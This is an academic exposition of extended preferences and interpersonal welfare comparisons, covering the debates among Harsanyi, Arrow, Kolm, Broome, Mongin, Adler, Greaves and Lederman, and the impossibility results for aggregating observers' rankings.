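The grading principle requires an observer who can rank Ana's position in state x against Ben's in state y, judging each by the tastes of the person in it. Someone who is neither Ana nor Ben might say "I would rather be Ben in y than Ana in x". It is not obvious what this speaker prefers, and the answer depends partly on what "Ben" stands for in the pair (y, Ben).

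### Three readings of a position

Mongin distinguishes three things "Ben" could stand for when an observer, Carla, prefers to be Ben in y. If it names a person, Carla would rather be that very man, living in y. If it stands for properties of Ben's preferences, such as how strongly he dislikes risk, she would rather live in y with preferences that have those properties. If it stands for the causes of Ben's preferences, she would rather live in y under the influences that made Ben want what he wants. A lack of wealth, for example, may be one cause of his dislike of risk.

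Carla cannot be Ben, and Mongin thinks that a person's identity goes beyond any list of features. But she could share Ben's dislike of risk, or could have had the upbringing that produced it. Mongin assumes that Ben and Carla could each have had different tastes and remained the same person, and that this holds even if Carla had Ben's tastes. On that assumption, Carla can prefer to live under the influences that shaped Ben without preferring to be a different person.

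Harsanyi favoured the causal reading in his 1977 book. On this reading, Carla doesn't have to feel what Ben feels. To judge whether it is better to be rich with expensive tastes or poorer with cheap ones, she reasons from what she knows about how such tastes work. This requires psychological laws precise enough for the task, and Harsanyi admitted that assuming them was far-fetched.

### The identity objection

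The economist Jerome Rothenberg argued against Harsanyi in 1961 that an observer who really takes on another person's attitudes is no longer the one making the judgement. Mamoru Kaneko and Alfred MacKay discussed the same difficulty in the 1980s.

If Carla takes on all of Ana's tastes, she can tell whether Ana is better off in x or in y, and if she takes on Ben's instead, she can tell the same about Ben. But to compare (x, Ana) with (y, Ben), she needs a single standpoint for judging both. If she uses Ana's tastes, she judges Ben's life as Ana would, and if she uses her own, she repeats the mistake of Suppes's observer with the pork and the beef. If she sets aside everybody's tastes, she has no basis for preferring either position.

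It is also unclear what Carla would be preferring. The British philosopher Bernard Williams attributed an early version of this problem to Leibniz. According to Williams, as quoted in Futility Closet's *Unable Was I* (2022), Leibniz told someone who wished to be King of China that he was only wishing to cease to exist and for China to have a king. Williams's own example was Napoleon. In Dilip Ninan's statement of the puzzle, it seems easy to imagine being Napoleon, and if we can imagine something, that is some reason to think it possible. But Ninan and Napoleon are two people, and two people could not have been one. We could say that Ninan has a bare inner self that might have been attached to Napoleon's body and mind instead, but many philosophers find this view of the self unappealing.

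Williams thought that imagining being Napoleon was more like playing a part. An actor playing Napoleon thinks "I" from Napoleon's point of view without supposing that he is Napoleon. Velleman (1996), in *Self to Self*, credits Williams with exposing a confusion about the words "I imagine that I am Napoleon". Someone who says this need not be imagining that he and Napoleon are identical, although the wording suggests it.

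The legal scholar Matthew Adler raises this difficulty against Harsanyi in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* (2014). In his example, Sue Dean, a woman born in 1980, has to compare having Cleopatra's life, as the last ruler of the Ptolemaic dynasty, with having Shakespeare's, as the author of *Hamlet*. If the time of a person's birth is essential to who they are, Sue could have neither life. Adler thinks some attributes are surely essential in this way, even if birth dates are not.

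Sue could leave out any attributes she couldn't have had and imagine only the rest, such as Cleopatra's wealth, her love of power and her imprisonment by the Romans. This helps only if the attributes she leaves out make no difference to welfare. If her own memories and experiences are essential to her, she would have to leave out most of Cleopatra's inner life. She could instead compare only what the two lives feel like from the inside, but Adler thinks this leaves out too much as well. He considers Shakespeare's life much better than that of an imagined "Fakespeare" who has exactly the same experiences, including the belief that his plays are great, but whose plays are junk.

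### Comparing tastes without having them

Rothenberg's objection depends on Carla having Ben's tastes while she makes the comparison, but on the causal reading she doesn't. Ben's tastes, like his income, are part of the life she is considering, and the preference is one she has now. People make similar judgements about themselves. A woman deciding whether to train as a musician may know that the training will change what she enjoys, but she can still decide which life she would rather have.

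The acceptance principle doesn't determine how Carla should rank a life of Ben's against one of Ana's. She has to use her own values for that, so another observer could follow the principle just as faithfully and rank the two lives differently.

Adler raises another objection to Mongin's wording, which combines a social state with the causes of a person's preferences. Suppose Ben has a mild health problem that doesn't affect his preferences. An observer who considers only the social state and those causes would ignore the problem, although it makes Ben's life worse. Harsanyi's formula avoids this because it has a separate entry for a person's circumstances, which include health.

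### Preferences about who one is

Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, defend the idea that one can even prefer to be another person. They start from ordinary speech, in which "John would prefer being Queen Victoria to being Spartacus" is as good a sentence as one about which of two bicycles he would prefer to ride. John can't choose to be Queen Victoria, but, as Arrow argued, people can prefer what they can't choose.

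Their main argument draws on a puzzle about belief. The philosopher John Perry describes noticing in a supermarket that someone is spilling sugar. He straightens the sack in his own trolley only when he realises that he is the one making the mess. Another philosopher, David Lewis, describes a madman named Heimson who believes he is David Hume. Heimson may know that Heimson isn't Hume, but he still has the false belief he would express by saying "I am Hume". Philosophers call such beliefs self-locating because they concern which person one is.

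Centred worlds are one way to describe such beliefs. A centred world is a pair (x, i) of a possible world x and a person i at its centre, and a belief corresponds to a set of these pairs. The belief that Hume was born in Edinburgh contains every pair in which Hume was born there in x, whoever i is. Heimson's belief "I was born in Edinburgh" contains every pair in which i was born there in x.

Greaves and Lederman apply the same idea to preferences. Makena and Laurence are in a restaurant, and each will eat either meat or fish, so there are four possible worlds. Each can be centred on either person, which makes eight centred worlds. Makena's ordinary preference for meat is between worlds centred on her. If she would rather be herself eating meat than Laurence eating fish, she ranks a world centred on her above one centred on Laurence. This comparison involves nothing impossible, because in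 the world centred on Laurence he has his own tastes and nobody has to turn into anyone else. A centred world has the same form as the pair (x, i), so the notation of the earlier sections needs no change.

Adler had already considered a self-locating version of Harsanyi's proposal and rejected it. He argued that Sue knows she isn't Cleopatra, so "I am Cleopatra" can only be a fiction to her, and people's preferences about fiction are a poor guide to welfare. Sue might want to live to eighty as a contented accountant but prefer the story of an addict who is killed at fifty just after resolving to give up drugs. An observer with amnesia could take both lives seriously as possibilities, but she would lack the self-knowledge that Adler thinks a well-informed preference requires.

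Greaves and Lederman reply that no amnesia is necessary. If Makena is ill and knows she will stay ill, she can still prefer to be cured, so a person can seriously prefer something she knows to be false. This seems right, and together with the centred worlds it answers the objection that such preferences are incoherent. But when asked about Cleopatra, Sue may enjoy the story instead of thinking about living the life. She has to be asked carefully, and we would need some way of telling which she had done.

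Greaves and Lederman treat centred worlds as only one possible model, and one of the two doubts that it is the best treatment of cases like Heimson's. Their defence of the coherence of extended preferences requires only that some account of self-locating belief succeeds, since that account should then work for preferences too. They do reject extended preferences as a basis for comparing welfare, but for reasons unrelated to coherence.

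### Adler's sympathetic observer

Adler thinks that Harsanyi's proposal would fail even if Sue could imagine being anyone, because people often prefer things that do nothing for their own welfare. Parfit imagines meeting a seriously ill stranger and strongly wanting him to recover. If the stranger recovers and Parfit never hears of it, Parfit's wish has come true, but his own life has not gone better.

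Preferences about whom to be can also fail to match who is better off. Suppose five people have incomes of $20,000, $40,000, $60,000, $80,000 and $100,000. An observer who cares equally about all five may not mind whether she is the poorest or the richest, because the distribution is the same either way. Yet the poorest person is worse off than the richest, at least if everyone would like more money. Similarly, an observer who believes in punishment may prefer being a wrongdoer who goes to prison to being one who goes unpunished, although prison is worse for the wrongdoer.

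Adler therefore replaces empathy with sympathy. To compare Ana's life in x with Ana's life in y, Carla considers which state she would prefer if she cared only about Ana, without having to imagine becoming Ana. Sue can likewise hope, for Cleopatra's sake, that Cleopatra died by snakebite rather than spending her life in a Roman prison, even if Sue could never have been Cleopatra.

Carla can't compare Ana in x with Ben in y this way, because she can't care only about Ana and only about Ben at the same time. Adler asks her instead to judge directly which of them is better off. If her judgements are inconsistent, for example because she ranks three positions in a circle, she revises them. Adler then suggests pooling the judgements of many well-informed observers. Ana in x is at least as well off as Ben in y if all the observers rank her position at least as high as his. If some rank her position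 higher and others rank his higher, neither position is better.

Adler does not require the acceptance principle. Carla might care about Ana and still think that Ana undervalues her health, so Carla could rank Ana's lives differently than Ana does. For readers who find this paternalistic, he offers a version in which Ana's self-interested preferences determine how her lives rank.

An obvious criticism is that Adler's account is circular, because he explains who is better off by asking people who is better off. He replies that the circularity is harmless, because the facts about welfare depend on what people think about welfare. Similarly, one might say that a thing is red if it looks red to normal observers. But people can see that something is red without having a reason, whereas someone who judges that Ana is better off than Ben usually gives one, such as her health or how much she enjoys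 her life. One might then say that her health and enjoyment make her better off, and that observers only notice this.

Greaves and Lederman raise a related objection. Economists turned to extended preferences to derive comparisons of welfare from preferences. But when Carla compares Ana with Ben on Adler's account, she forms a belief about their welfare, so the most important comparisons no longer come from preferences. This might not trouble Adler, who thinks nobody has explained welfare without using evaluative ideas somewhere. But anyone who hoped to derive such comparisons from preferences alone can't use his construction.

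### Hare's claim about grasping a preference

In *Moral Thinking* (1981), R. M. Hare linked one person's preferences to another's more directly. He claimed that if I fully know what someone wants, I will acquire an equally strong preference about what should happen to me if I were in that person's place, with that person's tastes. Allan Gibbard called this Conditional Reflection, and Rabinowicz examines it in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?* (2009). Hare thought the claim was true because of what "I" means, since to call a person "I" is partly to take that person's side.

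If Hare is right, Carla can keep her own standpoint and still have a preference that matches Ben's. On his view, because Ben prefers y, Carla must prefer that y come about if she were Ben. This is the acceptance principle with strength of preference added. But extended sympathy requires her to judge whether being Ben in y is better than being Ana in x, and Hare's claim doesn't settle that. Adding strength also assumes that Carla's preferences and Ben's have a common scale, which Hare more or less takes for granted, as Rabinowicz notes.

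Rabinowicz gives a counterexample to Hare's claim. If I were a sadist, I would want to cause pain, but knowing this doesn't make me want pain to be caused if I am a sadist. So Hare's claim applies at most to preferences that one doesn't regard as corrupt or irrational. Rabinowicz suggests that it may be better to treat the claim as a standard for well-integrated people than as a truth about the word "I".

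Hare wanted his claim to lead to utilitarianism. Rabinowicz illustrates the argument with a lecturer who would like to cycle to work while two students wait for him. His preference for cycling has strength 4, and the students' preferences against it have strengths 3 and 2. The lecturer imagines being each student and so acquires their preferences. Hare says that the lecturer should weigh all three preferences as he would weigh conflicting wishes of his own. The total for cycling is 4 − 3 − 2 = −1, so he should drive.

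G. F. Schueler and Ingmar Persson noticed that the three preferences don't conflict, because the lecturer wants to cycle in the actual situation and not to cycle in two imaginary ones where he is one of the students. Hare answered that a moral judgement must be the same for all three situations, so the lecturer has to see whether his wish to cycle can be extended to the other two. With one student this gives the utilitarian result, because the stronger preference decides the outcome. With two students it doesn't, because the lecturer's preference of 4 outweighs the 3 in one situation and the 2 in the other, and the students' preferences are never added together.

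Rabinowicz and Bertil Strömberg proposed that the lecturer should look for one preference to hold in all three situations, while changing his existing preferences as little as possible. If we measure the change by adding up squared differences, as in ordinary geometry, the answer is the average of the three, −1/3, and he should drive. Other measures can give different answers. If the strengths were 6, 0 and −3, adding up squared differences would give 1, in favour of the action, but adding up absolute differences would give 0. Squaring gives extra weight to large departures from anyone's preference, which looks like a concern for fairness. Rabinowicz admits that he can't explain why such a measure should yield utilitarianism, which doesn't take fairness into account.

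The philosopher Zeno Vendler argued that the problem never arises, because a lecturer who imagines being a student is considering the same situation from a different point of view. Their preferences therefore do conflict. Rabinowicz thinks this saves one part of Hare's argument but undermines another. Hare's claim is plausible because people care about themselves, including what would happen to them in circumstances they will never face. But when the lecturer cares about himself, he cares about a particular person. If imagining being the student means taking up somebody else's point of view, his concern for himself gives him no reason to adopt the student's wishes. In Greaves and Lederman's model, it makes sense for him to have preferences about being the student, but they don't have to match the student's.

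## Whether everyone would make the same comparisons

Suppose that Carla would rather be Ben in y than Ana in x, while Dan, another observer, would rather be Ana in x. Both can follow the acceptance principle, because it leaves open how to compare different people. Of the 24 ways to rank the four positions without ties, six satisfy the principle.

The disagreement matters if we want to know whether Ben in y is better off than Ana in x. Broome (1993) points out in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference* that we can hardly draw that conclusion from Carla's preference if Dan's supports the opposite one. Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism also needs agreement, since otherwise each observer adds up utilities on their own scale. Harsanyi, Arrow and the French economist Serge-Christophe Kolm argued that observers would agree if they described the positions fully enough. Uniformity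 is the assumption that all observers have the same extended preferences.

### One set of psychological laws

In 1955 Harsanyi suggested what to do when two people have opposite preferences between two situations. We should look for the psychological differences that explain the disagreement and then use what we know of human psychology to judge how far they raise or lower each person's satisfaction. By 1977 he had turned this advice into an argument:

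1. Differences between people's preferences have causes, such as genes, education and experience. Let R be the full list of causes for one person.
2. The same psychological laws connect causes with preferences in everybody.
3. A single function v(x, R) therefore gives the utility that anyone shaped by R would get from circumstances x.
4. Observers who know the laws and the facts will all get the same answer when they compare Ana's value of v with Ben's.

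Elsewhere in his 1977 work, Harsanyi called the assumption behind this argument the similarity postulate. He held that once we allow for differences in taste, education and the like, it is reasonable to assume that people's basic psychological reactions to a situation are much the same. He thought we presuppose this whenever we compare people's welfare, and he did not think an experiment could test it directly.

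If the argument works, observers disagree only because they know too little. Harsanyi conceded that nobody knows the true form of v, so observers have to use rough personal estimates and should expect mistakes, especially about people from very different cultures. For example, an esoteric school of abstract art did not appeal to him at all, and he might have no way to tell whether its admirers enjoyed it greatly or were deceiving themselves. But he held that a judgement can be mistaken and still be meaningful.

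### Tastes as goods

Arrow reached a similar conclusion by extending the list of goods. Since he counted the ability to enjoy wine as a good alongside the wine, he could argue as follows:

1. Put everything that determines a person's satisfaction on the list, including tastes, abilities and other people's reactions.
2. Nothing then remains off the list that could make two people respond differently to the same entries.
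3. Everyone therefore has the same utility function u over complete lists.
4. Each social state x gives each person i a list, Gᵢ(x), so the utility of being i in x is u[Gᵢ(x)].

Ana and Ben can share this function and still disagree about policy, because x gives Ana a better list than y does, while y gives Ben the better one. Arrow treated u as ordinal, so it supports comparisons of levels but not of units.

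Arrow defended describing people by their qualities with a passage from the seventeenth-century philosopher Blaise Pascal. Pascal asked whether someone who loves a woman for her beauty really loves her, since smallpox could destroy her beauty without killing her, and the love would end. He concluded that we never love a person, only qualities.

Kolm had taken much the same approach in *Justice et équité* (1971). If two people's preferences seem to differ, something must cause the difference, and he proposed to place that cause "within the object of the preferences". Suppose Ben likes loud music because he grew up with it, and Ana doesn't like it. We then ask them about loud music together with a childhood full of it, rather than about loud music alone. If we do this for every cause of disagreement, Kolm argued, the preferences that remain must be identical. He called the result a fundamental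 preference, and thought it described the tastes and needs of a society's "representative individual".

### Causes and objects of preference

Broome, a British philosopher and economist, thinks that these arguments confuse what causes a preference with what the preference is about. One of his examples concerns a person whose taste for comfort grows with age. At age t, the following formula represents this person's preferences between amounts of comfort, c, and excitement, e:

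U = (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e.

If we divide the formula by t/100, we get another one:

V = log c + (100/t − 1) log e.

At any given age, the two formulas rank all combinations of comfort and excitement in the same order, so they describe the same preferences. If comfort stays at 60 and excitement at 40, U rises from 3.85 at age 40 to 3.93 at age 60 (with natural logarithms), while V falls from 9.63 to 6.55. Neither change shows whether the person likes getting older, because the preferences are about comfort and excitement, and age only explains them.

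The confusion is easier to miss when the same thing is both a cause and an object of preference. Broome supposes that comfort is addictive, so the weight a person gives it depends on how much they already have. If Ana has 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement, and Ben has 40 of comfort and 60 of excitement, then by Broome's formulas Ana gives comfort a weight of 0.6 and Ben gives it 0.4, even though the same psychological law governs both.

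| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| First formula (U) | 3.93 | 3.93 |
| Second formula (V) | 6.55 | 9.83 |

The first formula makes Ana and Ben equally well off, while the second puts Ben far ahead. Both are consistent with the same preferences and the same causes of those preferences, so a psychologist who knew everything about these would still have no reason to choose one formula over the other. Harsanyi's v(x, R) has the same problem if it rests on preferences alone. It represents how a person shaped by R ranks different circumstances, but including the causes of preferences does not put Ana's and Ben's numbers on a common scale.

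Kolm could answer that an observer with extended preferences already includes the causes in what she ranks. Carla, for example, compares whole lives, including the upbringing that goes with each. Broome replies that upbringing then has two roles, because Carla's own upbringing still shapes how she ranks those lives and the upbringings in them. A complete psychology would give one function for everybody, with a separate variable for the causes that act on the observer. The function would yield a different ranking of lives for each set of those causes.

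Broome, for example, would rather be an academic, even in the conditions British academics faced at the time, than a financial adviser in the conditions financial advisers enjoy, because an academic has some slight chance of adding something worthwhile to knowledge. He knows that he wouldn't value knowledge this way if he had a financial adviser's character, but he does value it now, and he expects a financial adviser to have the opposite preference. Kolm seems to think that we escape the influence of a cause of our preferences by including it in what we are judging, which Broome calls a fantasy.

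### If nothing of the observer remains

Broome finds another argument for uniformity in Harsanyi and Arrow, which does not depend on causes:

1. If Carla had all of Ben's characteristics, nothing of her own personality would be left. How good his life would be for her is therefore just how good it is for him.
2. The same is true of Dan or anyone else. If being Ben in y would be better for Carla than being Ana in x, it would be better for everyone.
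3. People prefer what would be better for them.
4. Everyone therefore has the same extended preferences.

Broome accepts the first two steps and rejects the third. One defence of the third step is that getting what you prefer is what makes your life go well. But then Ben would be better off than Ana because Carla, a stranger to both, prefers his life, which is hard to believe. Another defence is that people usually recognise what is good for them. But people make mistakes, so this would show at most that rational and well-informed observers agree. Arrow and Harsanyi both accepted that limit.

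Broome finds even this weaker conclusion implausible. He values the chance to add to knowledge, the financial adviser values an opulent life, and he doubts that either is irrational or misinformed. Lives contain several kinds of good, and he thinks no objective scale fully settles how much of one kind is worth a given amount of another. Some lives are clearly better than others, but not every pair can be ranked. He suspects that people who believe in uniformity assume there is a single good, such as happiness, which every life contains in some definite quantity.

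If there is only one such good, the third step becomes more plausible, at least for observers who care only about how their own lives go. But then the facts about that good would be enough to determine whether Ben is better off than Ana, and we wouldn't need the observers' preferences to make the comparison.

### Predicting satisfaction and wanting the life

Mongin objects to uniformity without relying on Broome's distinction. He adapts La Fontaine's fable of a rich, worried banker and a poor, cheerful shoemaker. In his version, the banker would give up his money for the shoemaker's light heart, while the shoemaker would accept the banker's worries along with his wealth. Each fully understands the other's life, including his tastes and worries, yet they rank the two lives in opposite order. Nothing in the theory of extended preferences rules this out.

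Suppose complete psychological knowledge showed that the Shoemaker's preferences are better satisfied than the Banker's. Both men could accept this, and the Shoemaker could still want to change places, because predicting how satisfied someone is differs from wanting that person's life. The psychological laws would at best produce agreement about how satisfied each man is.

Predicting the observers' own preferences doesn't help either. With enough knowledge of causes, everyone could agree that the Banker prefers one life and the Shoemaker the other, but the two preferences would still be opposed. Even if every preference has causes, it doesn't follow that every observer's preferences have the same ones.

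Mongin points out that when Harsanyi argues for uniformity, he stops discussing preferences and discusses amounts of utility. This is a different criticism from saying that Harsanyi mistakes a prediction for a preference. Harsanyi's function gives the utility an observer would assign to a position if certain causes had shaped his preferences. All observers may agree that this utility is higher for the Shoemaker than for the Banker, but it doesn't follow that anyone prefers, or should prefer, to be the Shoemaker. Harsanyi's theorem requires observers with the same preferences, because he turns those preferences into moral judgements.

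### Kolm's answer

Kolm replied to Broome in 1994 and published a correction to that reply, *The meaning of "fundamental preferences"* (Kolm 1995). The correction describes fundamental preferences as "interpersonally comparable, ordinal and eudemonistic", where "eudemonistic" means that they concern happiness. Kolm therefore ranks one position above another when the person in it is happier, whatever observers would choose for themselves.

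In a new foreword to *Justice and Equity* (1997), the English translation of his 1971 book, Kolm writes that a person's happiness is caused partly by their situation and partly by their capacity to be happy in it. The fundamental utility function gives the level of happiness that results from both. Kolm says explicitly that agreement in preferences would not be enough for his purpose. Even if Ana and Ben ranked all the extended alternatives in the same order, this wouldn't show that the same alternative makes them equally happy.

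Kolm also agrees that people differ in whom they would like to be. Two people may each want to be the other, like Mongin's Banker and Shoemaker. But he thinks anyone who says "I would rather be Ben" speaks as the person they already are, whereas a comparison of welfare concerns what it is like for Ben to be Ben and for Ana to be Ana.

Kolm argues that we can sometimes compare happiness directly. His example is a prisoner in Auschwitz in 1943 and a surfer on Malibu beach, and he thinks it would be insane to refuse to rank them on the ground that happiness is a private experience. He doesn't claim that we can rank every pair, but we usually don't need to for the policy he cares about most, which is helping the most miserable first. He also allows that we may have to define happiness more precisely, since one person may be more serene and another more excited.

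This answer meets Broome's mathematical objection. If v measures happiness, we can't divide it by a number that varies from person to person, because that would change what the function says about who is happier. But we then fix the scale by a judgement about happiness and no longer derive it from anybody's preferences. Broome denied only that people can compare welfare within ordinalism, by which he means the view that we can learn about a person's welfare only from preferences. In *Extended preferences* (1998), he treats this as a reason to reject ordinalism. He and Kolm therefore disagree less than their exchange suggests, although Broome would probably still ask how much serenity is worth how much excitement.

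### Attachments and individuality

Rawls objected to a shared ranking for a different reason. His *Social Unity and Primary Goods* (1982) quotes Kolm's passage about fundamental preferences and criticises the assumption that all rational members of society pursue a single common good. If everyone ranks whole lives by the same function, and that function covers convictions and loyalties as well as income, then everyone must prefer a higher-ranked life even when its convictions differ from their own. A devout woman would have to be willing to give up her faith if a contented unbeliever's life ranked higher. Rawls called such people "bare persons" because they would have no commitment they were unwilling to trade.

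Harsanyi could reply that the ranking belongs to moral judgement and need not guide anyone's own life. The devout woman can keep her faith and still judge, when she tries to be impartial, that the unbeliever is better off. This seems a fair answer if the ranking is a belief about welfare. But if it is supposed to be her preference about which life to lead, she doesn't have one that matches it, and the preference she would have after setting her faith aside is somebody else's.

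Arrow set out his own doubts at the end of his 1978 paper. The argument requires Ana, Ben and Carla to reach the same verdict when they compare Ana in x with Ben in y. But if Ben's satisfaction depends on an inner quality that Carla lacks, she has never had the experience that would let her judge what it is worth to him. She can only estimate it, with some probability of being right, so her judgement won't match his. This problem would arise even if everyone shared one utility function.

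Arrow thought his unease about reducing people to lists of qualities might be another form of the same difficulty. At the end of the passage he had borrowed, Pascal says we should stop mocking people who are honoured for their offices, because we love people only for borrowed qualities. Arrow thought this last line should make us hesitate. He suggested that each person may have something that can't be measured against anything in another, and that when we compare people we seem to deny this. He admitted that he could not express the thought well and was not sure he would defend it.

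### Shared culture

The British economist Ken Binmore gave a reason to expect agreement that doesn't depend on complete descriptions of people. In *Game Theory and the Social Contract*, published in two volumes in the 1990s, he used the term empathetic preferences for preferences such as Carla's for being Ben in y over being Ana in x. He thought that human beings evolved the capacity for them because it helps groups to settle disputes without fighting. In outline, his argument is:

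1. People often decide what is fair by asking what they would agree to if they didn't know which role would be theirs. They need empathetic preferences to answer.
2. They learn these preferences from the people around them, and they tend to copy those who do well.
3. The preferences keep changing until nobody would gain by adopting different ones. Binmore called this an empathy equilibrium.
4. People who share a culture and a history therefore tend to end up with the same empathetic preferences.

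Broome's distinction between causes and objects doesn't undermine Binmore's argument, since Binmore expects people in a group to agree because the same causes act on all of them. For the same reason, he doesn't guarantee that societies with different histories will agree. Even within one society, people may not fully agree. The academic and the financial adviser in Broome's example presumably grew up in much the same culture, but they still disagree about whose life to prefer.

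A shared standard of this kind might also have little to do with welfare. In Binmore's model, once empathetic preferences have had time to adapt, the division people regard as fair is the one they would have reached by bargaining openly with the power they already have. If Ben has always had more bargaining power than Ana, both may learn to weigh his gains against hers at a rate that justifies his larger share. They would then make the same comparison, but Ana would have no reason to think it accurate.

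## What follows when observers disagree

Carla thinks Ben in y is better off than Ana in x, and Dan thinks the opposite. Suppose neither is mistaken about the facts or about what the two lives are like. We could then say that each comparison holds only for the observer who makes it. We could also keep only the comparisons that every observer accepts, or look for a rule that combines the observers' rankings into one.

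### Comparisons relative to an observer

On the first view, "Ben in y is better off than Ana in x" is true for Carla and false for Dan, just as a dish can be delicious to one person and not another. Each observer still has a full ranking of positions and can apply the worst-off rule to it. Broome's and Mongin's objections make the search for uniformity look hopeless. It may also be unnecessary, because agreeing on the comparisons would not end the moral disagreement about x and y.

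But some comparisons don't seem to be relative. In *Aggregating extended preferences* (2016), Greaves and Lederman start from the fact that Queen Victoria was better off than an average Roman slave. If Dan would rather be the slave, a relativist has to say that the slave was better off relative to Dan, and that Dan is no more mistaken than anyone else. Greaves and Lederman set this view aside, as earlier defenders of extended preferences did.

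Relativism also leaves a society with as many rankings of positions as it has members, and the society still has to choose policies. Kamaga (2007), in *Non-dictatorial extensive social choice*, studies rules that combine these rankings into one ranking of social states. Ana and Ben each compare six pairs of positions across x and y, so such a rule can use twelve comparisons, while Arrow's could use only two.

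Suzumura asked how far this extra information helps to escape Arrow's theorem. The answers are mostly discouraging. Kamaga lists Suzumura's paper among several that reached impossibility results, and regards Kevin Roberts's 1980 theorem as the most serious of them. The theorem applies when there are at least three social states and the rule meets all of Arrow's conditions except the ban on dictators. Here the rule must work for every possible combination of rankings of positions, and society's ranking of x and y may depend on how people rank all the positions in those two states, including other people's. Roberts proved that such a rule must have a dictator, meaning a person such that society ranks x above y whenever he or she prefers his or her own position in x to the one in y.

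A rule that works for every combination of rankings must work even when people violate the acceptance principle. If everyone followed that principle, society could apply leximin to Ana's ranking of positions and still meet the other conditions. Ana would not be a dictator in Roberts's sense, because she would sometimes judge Ben to be worse off, and his preference would then prevail over hers. But society would be relying only on Ana's comparisons between herself and Ben, which Ben might reject.

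Kamaga also considers a stronger Pareto condition, under which society prefers x if somebody prefers it and nobody prefers y, each judging by their own position. The only possible rules then follow one person's preferences about his or her own position, use a second person's only to break ties, and ignore what people think about each other's positions. Kamaga proposes letting ties be intransitive, which allows a rule that treats everyone alike. But under slightly stronger conditions, the only such rule follows the Pareto principle and declares a tie whenever people disagree, so x and y tie for Ana and Ben.

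### Leaving some positions unranked

A more cautious option is to accept that we can't rank every pair of positions. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, describes a person by a psychological state, which includes tastes and memories, and a physical state, which includes health and wealth. His ranking of combinations of the two is transitive but may leave some pairs unranked. It must follow each person's own ranking of physical states, as the acceptance principle requires. It must also allow some comparisons between any two people. However well off Ana is, some physical state, possibly an extreme one, would make Ben at least as well off as her, and another would make him no better off than her.

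Pivato argues that people already make comparisons of this kind within their own lives. Someone may know that she enjoys playing the piano more than she did as a teenager, although her character has changed since then. If she can compare herself with a past self who had a different psychology, she can perhaps compare herself with some other people too.

In one of his models, everyone's welfare has the same unit, but we don't know exactly how the zeros on different people's scales line up. The possible error grows with the psychological distance between the people being compared. We call one person better off than another only if the gap between their welfare figures exceeds the possible error. The following table applies this to Ana and Ben, with three assumptions about the error.

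| Positions | Error up to 3 | Error up to 4.5 | Error up to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben in y (9), Ana in y (0) | Ben better off | Ben better off | Ben better off |
| Ben in y (9), Ana in x (4) | Ben better off | Ben better off | No ranking |
| Ben in x (4), Ana in y (0) | Ben better off | No ranking | No ranking |
| Ben in x (4), Ana in x (4) | No ranking | No ranking | No ranking |

If the error is at most 3, Ana in y is worse off than anyone in x, so x still ranks higher under the worst-off rule. If the error could be 4.5, Ben in x might be worse off than Ana in y, and the rule can't rank the two states. The sum is higher in y in every column, because moving Ben's zero changes his figure by the same amount in both states.

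The gaps may mean that one person really is better off and we can't tell which, or that there is nothing to find out. Pivato compares this to the timing of distant events. In classical physics, either one event came first or they were simultaneous, even if nobody can measure which. In special relativity, there may be no fact about their order.

For Pivato, the ranking is a matter of objective fact and does not express any observer's preferences. But he suggests that we could construct one from a jury by keeping only the comparisons on which all the jurors agree. Agreement by a majority is not enough, because the majority's comparisons can form a cycle. Suppose nine jurors compare three positions, p, q and r. Four rank them p, q, r, three rank them q, r, p, and two rank them r, p, q. Then six jurors put p above q, seven put q above r, and five put r above p.

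He thinks that even crude comparisons can settle many policy questions, such as whether to move money from the very rich to the very poor. Greaves and Lederman doubt that even crude comparisons would be possible under Adler's proposal, which pools observers' rankings by requiring unanimity. If one rational and well-informed person thinks education is bad for people, we can no longer say that more education makes a life better, other things being equal. In any sizeable country, somebody will probably disagree about almost every pair of positions.

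Disagreement among observers is a more serious problem if they report which life they would prefer than if they judge who is better off. Few observers would hesitate to say that someone safe and healthy is better off than someone in a concentration camp. We could also choose observers who judge welfare well, but to do that we would already need some idea of what makes one person better off than another.

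### Arrow's problem one level up

Greaves and Lederman therefore ask whether some other rule could combine the observers' rankings of positions into a single ranking by welfare. They relax several of Arrow's conditions. The rule may leave pairs unranked, and ties need not be transitive. It must still meet these conditions:

- If every observer strictly prefers one position to another, the rule ranks it higher.
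- If the rule ranks p above q and q above r, it ranks p above r.
- How the rule ranks two positions depends only on how the observers rank those two.
- The rule treats all observers alike. It may give Ana's preferences extra weight when it compares Ana's own positions, provided that it does the same for everybody else.
- The observers' preferences can vary widely. There is a large set of positions such that, for any four of them, the observers could have any combination of rankings.

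Greaves and Lederman prove that every observer then has a veto over every pair in that set, and they call such a rule spineless. If Dan prefers q to p, the rule can't rank p above q, even if everyone else prefers p.

With two observers, the first steps of Arrow's proof still work. If the rule ever ranks a pair as Carla does when Dan ranks it the opposite way, it must follow Carla's ranking on every pair, so it doesn't treat the two observers alike. To treat them alike, it must never rank a pair against either observer's judgment. Arrow's rule would then have to declare a tie whenever the observers disagreed, which leads to a contradiction. This rule can leave the pair unranked, so it is consistent but gives very little guidance.

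Using the observers' utilities instead of their rankings doesn't help as long as the third condition holds. Each observer's utilities have their own zero and unit, just as Ana's and Ben's did, so we can't compare the strengths of Carla's and Dan's preferences.

Greaves and Lederman consider three ways out. One is to deny that the rule must cover such varied preferences, since people actually have only one set of preferences. But if welfare depends on preferences, there must be an answer to how well off people would have been with different ones. Another is to give up the second condition and forbid only rankings that go in a circle. Then p could be better than q, and q better than r, without p being better than r. They suspect that most people would rather abandon the preference theory of welfare than accept this.

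They recommend dropping the third condition, Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives. In voting theory, one argument for this condition is that it prevents people from gaining by misreporting their preferences, but no one is voting here. They also reject the best-known rule that violates it, the Borda rule, which gives each position points for its place in each observer's ranking. If places in a ranking were a good guide to welfare, we could compare the place of x in Ana's own ranking with its place in Ben's, and we wouldn't need extended preferences.

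The Kemeny–Young rule seems more promising to them. It chooses the ranking with the fewest disagreements, counted across all observers and all pairs. For the nine jurors it chooses p, q, r, which has ten disagreements: three about p and q, two about q and r, and five about p and r. It therefore puts p above r, although five of the nine jurors prefer r. If all the jurors moved q to the bottom without changing their minds about p and r, the rule would put r above p.

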